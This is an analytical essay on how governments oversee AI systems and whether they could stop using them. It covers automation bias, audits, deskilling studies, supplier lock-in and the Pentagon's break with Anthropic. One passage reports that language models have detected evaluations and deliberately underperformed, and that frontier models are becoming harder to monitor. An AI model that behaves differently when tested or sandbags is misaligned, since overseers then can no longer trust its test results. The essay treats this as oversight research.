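Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on automated advice *automation bias*. The best-known review, by Parasuraman and Manzey in 2010, covers pilots, medical staff and soldiers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it as finding that people skip their own checks mostly because attention is scarce, and skip more when they are busy. A 2012 review of software that helps doctors make decisions found that over-reliance could lead them to adopt wrong judgements. Both reviews predate today's language models, which produce a fluent explanation with every answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that this fluency makes the advice more credible. That seems likely, but the older reviews could not have tested it.

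Experiments on public decisions have had less consistent results. In two Dutch experiments, members of the public judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They deferred no more to the prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern researchers call *selective adherence*. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, the pattern did not appear. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

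*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers received advice from a mock system for predicting crime. They used the advice selectively, trusting and following recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Adding explanations did not increase their trust.

These results are evidence against the idea that officials obey whatever appears on the screen. An officer who follows only the advice she already agrees with has kept her authority. But the results also suggest that human review is a weak safeguard, because she will miss mistakes that look right to her. If a system learned from her predecessors' decisions, it may well make the same mistakes that she would. The experiments also asked people for only a few judgements under little pressure, so they provide little evidence about how a caseworker judges the thirtieth file of the day.

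Governments nevertheless rely on human review more than on almost any other safeguard. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to override the algorithm's output, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, relying on that oversight anyway makes faulty systems look safe, which helps agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. Green gave the Financial Times a practical reason for the first flaw, which is that overseers have many cases and little time (reported in Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025).

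An office can't tell whether review works just by counting overrides. Suppose a system drafts 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Staff read every draft and override 200, correcting 120 mistakes and replacing 80 right answers with wrong ones. Review therefore reduces the number of errors from 500 to 460. The override rate is 2%, and it would still be 2% if all 200 overrides had been correct or if staff had picked the 200 at random.

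Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain democratic approval before adoption. This would create the formal decision to delegate that is now missing, and that decision could later be repealed. These requirements may be hard to apply to a chatbot that staff have already started using on their own. American policy has mostly continued to rely on human reviewers. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a person "in the loop" is becoming the default answer in both federal and state proposals.

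Researchers disagree about whether the drift is avoidable. Niu suggests that it may be a "structural inevitability" of managing complex organisations. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies can adopt AI without losing responsibility, and blame any loss on particular choices in the design of the technology and the institution. The example of the caseworker with 40 files supports their view. With 15 files a day, she could work out nine of them afresh. Somebody chose to give her 40, although it may not have felt like a choice in an office under pressure to cut costs.

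Niu also looked for signs of the drift in national statistics. If digital administration absorbs errors before anyone outside notices, countries with more of it should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu tracked changes within each of ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and the AI Incident Database, which draws on public sources such as news reports. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year fell by about ten percentage points. When the database did record incidents, the number per person had no clear relationship with the index.

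This is weak evidence. The main estimate rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method gives a significant result, but it uses only the six countries where the record changed from year to year. The database also includes failures by private companies, which have little to do with a government's online services. Niu accepts that the figures cannot rule out a more benign explanation, that well-run digital governments have fewer failures. Niu presents the exercise as a check on whether the theory is plausible, and it can hardly support a stronger claim.

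### Audits, complaints and reasons

Legislatures have always had to supervise people who know more than they do. Members of a finance committee cannot rebuild a central bank's model of the economy, but they can see whether inflation hit the target, question the governor, and appoint someone else next time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that these checks work separately, so a bank that explains itself badly must still face the committee, and its governor may lose the job even after impressing the members.

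Audits are the form of police-patrol oversight suited to a system that handles thousands of similar cases. If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, an auditor who recognises every error on sight has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300. An auditor who recognises only one error in five has a 45% chance with the same sample, and needs about 1,500 cases to get back to 95%. A large gap in knowledge therefore makes audits expensive well before it makes them useless, which happens only when the auditor can't recognise any errors.

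The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind contrast work that is easy to verify, such as a formal mathematical proof, with open-ended research, where checking takes expensive labour or a good deal of trust. An auditor can recalculate a pension quickly, but nobody may ever find out whether a child would have been safer in care. Tomašev and colleagues also observe that where mistakes matter most, the cost of close monitoring may make a human worker cheaper. They worry, too, about chains of AI agents that each carry out any request that doesn't break a rule, because a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through the whole chain uncorrected. An auditor who samples only the final output may see that something is wrong without knowing where it began.

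Complaints, McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarms", exposed faults in several of the systems that governments have withdrawn. They can expose a wrongly refused benefit, but a family wrongly granted one will not object. People also don't complain when they don't know that a system has flagged them, as with SyRI. Niu argues that smooth digital procedures muffle complaints further. But in Robodebt, Niu's main example, complaints were loud within months, and ministers ignored them.

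AI may also produce so many public objections that officials ignore them. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all said that public comments on proposed rules had led to at least some substantive changes. But *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) argues that comments were informative partly because they were expensive. Someone who paid a lawyer to write forty technical pages probably had a real stake in the rule. Now anyone can produce such pages for almost nothing, and an agency that can't tell which comments reflect a real stake may discount them all. Fake comments were already common before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake.

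The third method is to require reasons. An agency that must explain itself has to find an explanation that will withstand hostile scrutiny, which rules out some decisions. *The Automated State*, a 2024 law review article, describes critics' charge that opaque and often proprietary systems cannot meet even basic demands for reasons when they impair people's rights. Language models create the opposite problem, because they can produce any number of reasons. Broughel doubts that agencies' stated reasons were ever reliably their actual reasons, and expects AI to improve the stated ones. A model that can write a persuasive case for refusing a claim can usually write an equally persuasive case for granting it. The effort of justifying a bad decision used to discourage officials from making it, and language models have removed much of that effort.

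Broughel's essay responded to Caputo's optimism about AI in government. In a reply published with the essay, Caputo wrote that courts and the public, as well as Congress, could use AI to oversee agencies directly. This could help them a great deal with large volumes of material, such as a million comments on a single rule. It would help less with errors that their AI shares with the agency's, which is a real possibility if both systems come from the same supplier.

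### Whether the checks fail together

Rost argues that the separate checks on an expert body would all weaken at once if the body were vastly more capable than its overseers, because each check relies on the overseers' ability to tell good performance from bad. A committee overseeing a central bank needs this ability to judge the bank's reasons, question its governor or decide whether to replace the governor, and it more or less has it.

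Checks that depend on the same ability can fail together far more often than independent ones. Suppose three checks each miss a serious fault 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all depend on one ability, and that ability is missing in 20% of cases, all three miss it in 20% of cases. A government could go on holding hearings, publishing reports and reviewing appointments with no sign that these three safeguards now fail together.

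Rost's main case is a single hypothetical superintelligent system that has a limited role under a constitution and more or less tries to do its job. He raises the objection that his conclusion is built into his premises, since he defines the system as beyond human understanding and then finds that humans cannot oversee it. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for real institutions, so they are not rigged to fail everything. This only partly answers the objection, because Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, which makes it nearly true by definition that the checks fail. His claim that the checks fail together is more useful, and it also applies to ordinary systems. A town council has this problem if it buys a planning model that nobody on its staff understands.

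However, an AI system is in some respects much easier to examine than an official. An agency can store every input and output, and it can give the system the same file a thousand times with one fact changed. A caseworker put through the same test would remember the file and guess the purpose. According to Niu, the Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud risk. Anyone able to run that model could have detected this by changing the nationality on a sample of files and comparing the scores. Such a test gives overseers a check that does not depend on following the agent's reasoning, which is what Rost says they would lack.

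Such tests work best when the tester knows in advance that a factor, such as nationality, should make no difference, or can find out later what the right answer was. Rost similarly suggests limiting a superintelligent system to areas where people can judge it by results. Many political decisions can't be judged this way, because no one can rerun a country's budget with one item changed and see whether people are better off ten years later.

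To replay a decision, the agency also has to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the documents the search stage retrieved, but the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time a court asks for it. Even with all of these, many models give slightly different answers to the same question, so a replay shows how the system tends to decide but may not reproduce the decision in dispute.

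The comparison with officials also depends on a system behaving the same way in a test as at work. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Officials also behave better when inspected, but an agency can compare their inspected work with years of uninspected work that colleagues and claimants have seen. If nobody has read an AI system's drafts closely, its test results may be the only evidence the agency has.

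## Losing the ability to do the work without the system

A manager can order caseworkers who have spent five years approving an AI system's drafts to start writing their own decisions tomorrow. Whether the office could then cope depends on how much of its capacity to work without the system is left, and that capacity can decay without anyone deciding to give it up.

Staff usually lose practice first. Those who seldom work out a claim from the beginning become slower at it and less sure of their judgement. The office then loses posts at the next budget round, because approving drafts takes fewer people than writing them did. A shrinking office hires few recruits, so the older staff eventually retire without passing on what they know.

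Records change too. An old file might hold a doctor's letter about a claimant's bad back, while a new one holds only a mobility score that the system calculated from a hospital register. If the system stops, a caseworker can't do much with the score and has to ask the claimant for a letter.

Individual skill and organisational capacity can decline separately. An agency that needs 400 caseworkers has a much better fallback if it has 400 who are out of practice but would be back to normal within a month than if it has 60 excellent ones.

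Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that an organisation can lose capacity while its output improves. For example, applicants might receive clear and correct letters while no caseworker can explain how the agency reached its decisions. By the time somebody needs an explanation, the agency may have redesigned its workflow on the assumption that staff rarely need the judgement required to give one. Yao presents no data to support this argument. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, adds that an organisation can hand a task back to people much faster than it can restore their skill.

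### What happens to individual skill

The most relevant studies come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

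A fall of six percentage points is large, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, since the later patients included more men and were slightly younger. But other differences between the two periods could explain part of it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon, which could strongly affect how much they found.

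A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
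|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss may fade once the tool is gone. The two studies also used different measures, and the Polish one includes tiny adenomas that the Norwegian one excludes. Budzyń and colleagues found no change in the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, so perhaps the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths.

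The Norwegian study is closer to a recall, because the doctors stopped using the tool altogether. It suggests that trained professionals can keep their skills through some months of AI assistance. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and neither study covers people who have used AI for ten years or have never worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

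Experiments on students test whether people learn a skill at all when a system does the work, which matters once an agency starts training recruits on the system. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some classes practised with plain GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI. All the students then took a test unaided.

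Students who practised with plain GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students who used the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who practised alone.

The 17% has become a standard figure in discussions of deskilling, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The experiment assigned whole classrooms, only 44 of them, so chance differences between classrooms matter more than the number of students suggests. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalysed the data with a correction for this, and the probability of seeing a gap this large by chance rose from about 2% to about 11%. The test also came minutes after the practice,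 so it could not measure lasting harm.

The same limit applies to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In its first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. People who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

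Part of that gap may be an artefact of how participants were screened. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak solver with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment avoided this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). A third, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

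In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as the people without an assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who ask for hints, although the groups had scored similarly beforehand. The difference is consistent with the result for Bastani's tutoring version. A ministry might therefore preserve more skill with a system that points caseworkers to the relevant rule than with one that writes the decision.

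Liu and colleagues probably measured a loss of patience as much as a loss of skill, since fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions. Caseworkers might also lose patience on the afternoon their system goes down, but they would still be able to do the work without it the next morning.

### What happens to organisations

There is little evidence from public administration. None of these experiments involved caseworkers, tax inspectors or judges, and researchers have studied the fairness of automated government decisions more than whether an agency could go back to making them by hand. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how automation had largely removed individual caseworkers from decisions on student grants, leaving system designers, managers and staff who answered questions. They did not test whether the agency could have reversed the change.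 Arkansas had to bring back human assessment of home-care needs in a hurry after automating it.

A Canadian case shows the loss of posts more clearly, though it involved ordinary payroll software. Around the launch of its Phoenix pay system in 2016, the federal government replaced about 1,200 pay advisers in its departments with about 550 in one town in New Brunswick. The system then paid many public servants too much, too little or nothing. Canada's auditor general reported that more than 150,000 employees were waiting for corrections by mid-2017, and later criticised officials for having no contingency plan. The remaining advisers still knew how to do payroll, but there were too few of them, and the government hired hundreds of people to deal with the errors.

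A legislature can also cut its own capacity. The US Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 permanent staff and had written studies for congressional committees since the 1970s, on subjects such as missile defence and lie detectors. The Republican majority elected in 1994 wanted a smaller government and began with Congress. It cut House committee staff by about a third and stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995. Closing the office saved roughly $22 million a year.

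Congress closed the office three decades ago but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Supporters have tried several times to get it reopened and failed. The staff found other jobs long ago, and a new office would have to recruit people and earn the committees' trust again. Critics had called the office slow and said that other bodies could do its work. The loss was partial, because Congress still has the Congressional Research Service, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, created a science and technology team. No machine took over the office's work, but a legislature that gives up experts of its own must rely more on agencies and suppliers to tell it whether their systems work well.

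The number of caseworker posts an agency keeps matters a great deal if it has to stop using an AI system. Suppose an agency's 400 caseworkers handle 10,000 cases a day, or 25 each. The agency buys an AI system and keeps 60 caseworkers, who could handle 1,500 cases a day by hand. Then a court orders the agency to switch the system off. Hiring and training replacements takes 180 working days, during which 8,500 cases a day go unanswered and the backlog grows to 1.53 million.

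| Caseworkers kept | Cases they can handle a day | Backlog after 180 working days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 1,500 | 1,530,000 |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,440,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 900,000 |
| 320 | 8,000 | 360,000 |

If the agency got back to 400 caseworkers, it could only keep up with new cases, and the backlog would remain. With 500, it could clear an extra 2,500 cases a day and would catch up in 612 working days, or nearly two and a half years.

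If the 60 are out of practice and manage only 20 cases a day each, the backlog grows by another 54,000, far less than the 1.53 million caused by cutting posts. If the agency had kept all 400 at that slower speed, the backlog would be 360,000 even if nobody improved in 180 days. The experiments on deskilling may therefore measure the smaller part of the problem. Skill matters more in work where a mistake is dangerous, or where only a handful of people ever knew the job.

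These figures apply if the system stops suddenly. An agency that chooses when to stop using it can keep it running while hiring and training staff, and so avoid a backlog. During those 180 days, however, the system makes another 1.8 million decisions. If 1% of them are wrong, 18,000 people receive a wrong decision after the agency has already decided to remove the system. The agency could also send its 60 caseworkers the most urgent 15% of cases, which would help people about to lose their homes a lot, but wouldn't help anyone else.

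### A model in which skill never comes back

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim that dependence on AI can become practically irreversible. Their model tracks people's capability *H* and the share of work they delegate *D*, both between 0 and 1:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by *α*, but only from work they do themselves. They learn faster when they already know something, and the constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. They forget at a rate set by *β*, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the system's capability *K* exceeds their own and when others around them are delegating.

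For any *K* below 1, the model has two stable states. People either do all the work themselves and do it well, or delegate everything and can do none of it. Their starting point determines which state they reach.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some randomness added. Average capability stays above 0.80 while *K* is below 0.80, but it ends at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. They therefore place a threshold near 0.85, the paper's best-known number. From scores on four benchmarks, they estimate that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in 2023. If the threshold were real and exam scores were a fair guide to office work, AI would have passed the threshold for much of that work years ago.

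The threshold does not follow from the two equations alone. Under those equations, people who start at 0.95 and delegate almost nothing keep nearly all their capability at every *K* below 1. The simulated people start at about 0.8, and because the outcome depends on the starting point, a threshold just above 0.8 may partly reflect that choice. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that nobody has yet observed in practice.

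Their claim about irreversibility is easier to check. They write that recovery from zero takes on the order of 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*, and that with *α* at 0.05 capability would need about 2,000 time units to reach one half. But if delegation falls to zero, the forgetting term disappears, and the first equation has an exact solution. The time needed to reach capability *H* from nothing is

*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *H*))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*)).

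For *H* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/*α*, or 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the paper's figure. The longer estimate assumes that learning stays at its very slow initial rate. In the model, learning accelerates. When capability reaches 0.1, after about 50 time units, it is growing roughly ten times as fast as at the start. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same *ε*, which is much closer to the exact solution.

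Recovery is also less sensitive to *ε* than they suggest. If losing teachers and manuals made *ε* a hundred times smaller, the time to reach one half would only double, to about 9.2/*α*. A real profession may do worse, since it might need a minimum number of teachers to restart.

The model's dependent state persists because people go back to the system, which is much better than they are, and then stop learning. Suppose a government bans the system when people's capability is zero, but 5% of the work goes back to it. With the paper's standard settings and *K* at 0.9, delegation climbs from 5% to 50% in about five time units, at which point capability is still below 1%.

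To prevent a relapse, the ban would have to last until people were at least as good as the system, which takes about 135 time units starting from zero skill when *K* is 0.9. If *K* is 1 or more, people never stop wanting to delegate, so a permanent rule is needed to limit delegation. In this model, irreversibility depends on people continuing to delegate, because they can recover the skill if someone keeps the work away from the system for long enough.

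The 92 units amount to less than two years if a unit is a week, and nearly eight years if it is a month. Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores, where the unit is effectively a year, and estimated *α* at 0.013. At that rate, recovery to one half would take about 350 years. People can't learn that slowly, because children start school knowing almost no mathematics and most know a good deal of it ten years later.

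With only three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. But Park and colleagues use internet adoption as their measure of delegation, and students with internet access don't necessarily delegate their schoolwork. They also feed adoption into the model as data, so the fit does not test the second equation or the threshold.

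Countries that start with high scores tend to keep them, so it is fairly easy to account for most of the variation. The equation describes change, so it needs a starting score for each country. Its total of three parameters suggests that the fit took those scores from the data without counting them. If so, comparing it with a rival model that has 16 parameters is unfair, because 15 of those are starting levels, one for each country. Park and colleagues accept that the test scores, though consistent with their model, cannot establish that technology caused the decline.

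### Keeping people in practice

The model supports the simple remedy of making people do some of the work themselves. In the simulation with *K* at 0.9, capability ends at 0.159 without such a rule and at 0.305 if people must do 20% of their tasks without AI. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still end up with less than a third of full competence. They need to do 40% of the work unaided to stay just above half. No agency has tested these simulated results.

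The simulation also implies that a perfectly reliable system is worse for skill than one that sometimes fails. Capability ends at 0.127 with no failures and at 0.346 when the system is unavailable a quarter of the time. An agency could get the same practice from planned days without AI, which wouldn't delay claims the way an outage does.

A rule requiring practice would affect staffing as well as skill. In the invented agency, handling 20% of cases by hand means 2,000 a day, which takes 80 caseworkers, so an agency that kept only 60 could not comply. Those 80 would also need files that people can read, and they could train recruits. But if the system stopped, the backlog would still reach 1.44 million cases after 180 working days, only 6% less than with 60 caseworkers. To hold it to 360,000, the agency would have to keep 320 of its original 400 caseworkers, so the system would save only a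 fifth of the posts.

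## What makes withdrawal costly: suppliers, beneficiaries and rivals

An agency may keep enough caseworkers to do its work by hand and still find it hard to stop using an AI system. Its other software may depend on the supplier's software, the people who benefit from the system will want to keep it, and a rival that keeps a similar system may gain an advantage.

### Suppliers

Economists describe a customer as *locked in* when the cost of switching suppliers outweighs the benefit of a better offer. Suppose a rival offers a ministry an equivalent AI system for $10 million a year, but switching would cost a one-time $12 million. Over a four-year contract, that adds $3 million a year, so the current supplier can charge almost $13 million a year and still be cheaper than switching. The supplier could also charge $10 million and exploit its position in other ways, such as refusing changes the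 ministry wants.

Much of the $12 million goes on integration. Every program that sends files to the system needs answers in a certain form, so somebody has to rewrite and test each connection. Many systems make an archive searchable by storing each document as a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two suppliers' models produce different numbers for the same page, so the ministry also has to convert the whole archive again. The conversion is fairly cheap, but checking that the new system finds the right documents is slow, because someone has to know which ones those are.

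Secret work also requires security clearance, which new suppliers may need a year or more to obtain. Few companies make the most capable models, and even fewer have clearance.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, as a supplier while its military was using Claude in a war. Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the company received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on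 the Pentagon's classified networks. Analysts used it through Maven, an intelligence platform run by the contractor Palantir.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat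 the company as both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during those months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes the designation as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products.

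Some civilian agencies blocked Claude the same day, and several more did so within a week. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. But replacing Claude in military operations took much longer. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the armed forces used it in the war with Iran after the order to stop. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving that work, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

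Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, including everything on Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order and about five weeks after the deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (the Spanish version is BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The Korean outlet inews24, summarising the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

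Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. No one disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model or shut it down after delivery.

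The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, declined on 8 April to suspend the parallel designation during a war, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing military work. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing.

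The two cases were about the designation and the wider ban, not the Pentagon's right to change supplier. Judge Lin's March order left the Pentagon free to move to other companies, and her August ruling called that freedom undisputed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials replied, in the brief that Vincent describes, that the designation was a pretext and would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour. Thayer's argument supports changing supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells to the military should have to stop buying Anthropic's products for unrelated work.

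The dispute shows that a government can replace an important AI supplier in about seven months, even in wartime, though the conditions were favourable. The president and the defence secretary both wanted the change, and several rivals had comparable models ready. Claude also had a fairly limited role. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted by Scientific American, compares Claude to a chatbot sitting on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Replacing a system that carried out long tasks across many programs would have required much more rebuilding.

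There is little evidence about how the change affected the quality of the work. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great", and that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also denied that it had hampered operations. Both men had an interest in saying the transition had gone well. Kahn had predicted a problem that would be harder to notice, because staff who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for them while its replacement made different ones. Comparing error rates before and after would test this, but the work is classified. Contractors also bore some of the expense, because they had to rebuild products that contained Claude.

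The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so the case provides evidence about how hard it is to leave one supplier, but very little about how hard it would be to work without AI. Michael concluded that the military had been wrong to rely on a single model and should have several. Having several makes any one company easier to drop, but it could also make AI as a whole harder to give up, because people will plan more of the work on the assumption that some model is always available.

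Other parts of the government never fully stopped using Anthropic's models. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its new Mythos model, according to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In September, the company extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies at $1 per user until the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). A supplier might charge so little to attract customers who will later find it expensive to leave, though it might equally want the prestige of government work.

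Unlike most ministries, the Pentagon also had copies of Claude running on secure networks where Anthropic could not alter them, so the company could not have cut the military off overnight. A ministry that uses a model on the supplier's servers could lose access within hours.

### Beneficiaries and other defenders

Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted to shrink the welfare state, but neither cut its largest programmes much. The political scientist Paul Pierson explained why in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994). A cut causes a definite loss to people who know they are affected, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. Voters also punish losses more than they reward gains.

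A large programme gains defenders over time. People plan their retirement around a state pension, and organisations form to protect it. When Reagan proposed reducing pensions for early retirees in 1981, the Senate passed a resolution against the idea by 96 votes to none. Thatcher's government had more success in 1986, when it sharply reduced the future benefits of Britain's earnings-related state pension. That scheme had started only in 1978, so hardly anyone yet received much from it.

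The same imbalance can protect an AI system that does more harm than good. Suppose automated permits save 200 builders £50,000 each a year, while mistakes in the permits cost a million residents £15 each a year. Ending the system would leave the public £5 million a year better off overall. But each builder has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist and will do so, while a resident may not write a letter over £15.

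Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) generalised the argument. A process is *path-dependent* when each step along a path makes that path harder to leave. Pierson illustrates this with an urn containing one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After several hundred draws the share of red balls barely changes, but it could have settled at almost any value, and the first few draws had the most influence on the result.

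Pierson borrowed a list of conditions that produce this pattern in technology from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them apply to an AI system in a ministry. The ministry pays a large set-up cost, its staff learn to work with the system, other offices adopt it to exchange files more easily, and suppliers invest in whichever system they expect to prevail. Pierson thought politics was even more prone to the pattern than markets, because it has no prices to expose a bad choice and people who gain power can use it to change the rules in their favour. Lewis's count showed that many agencies still end, so defenders make recall harder but not impossible.

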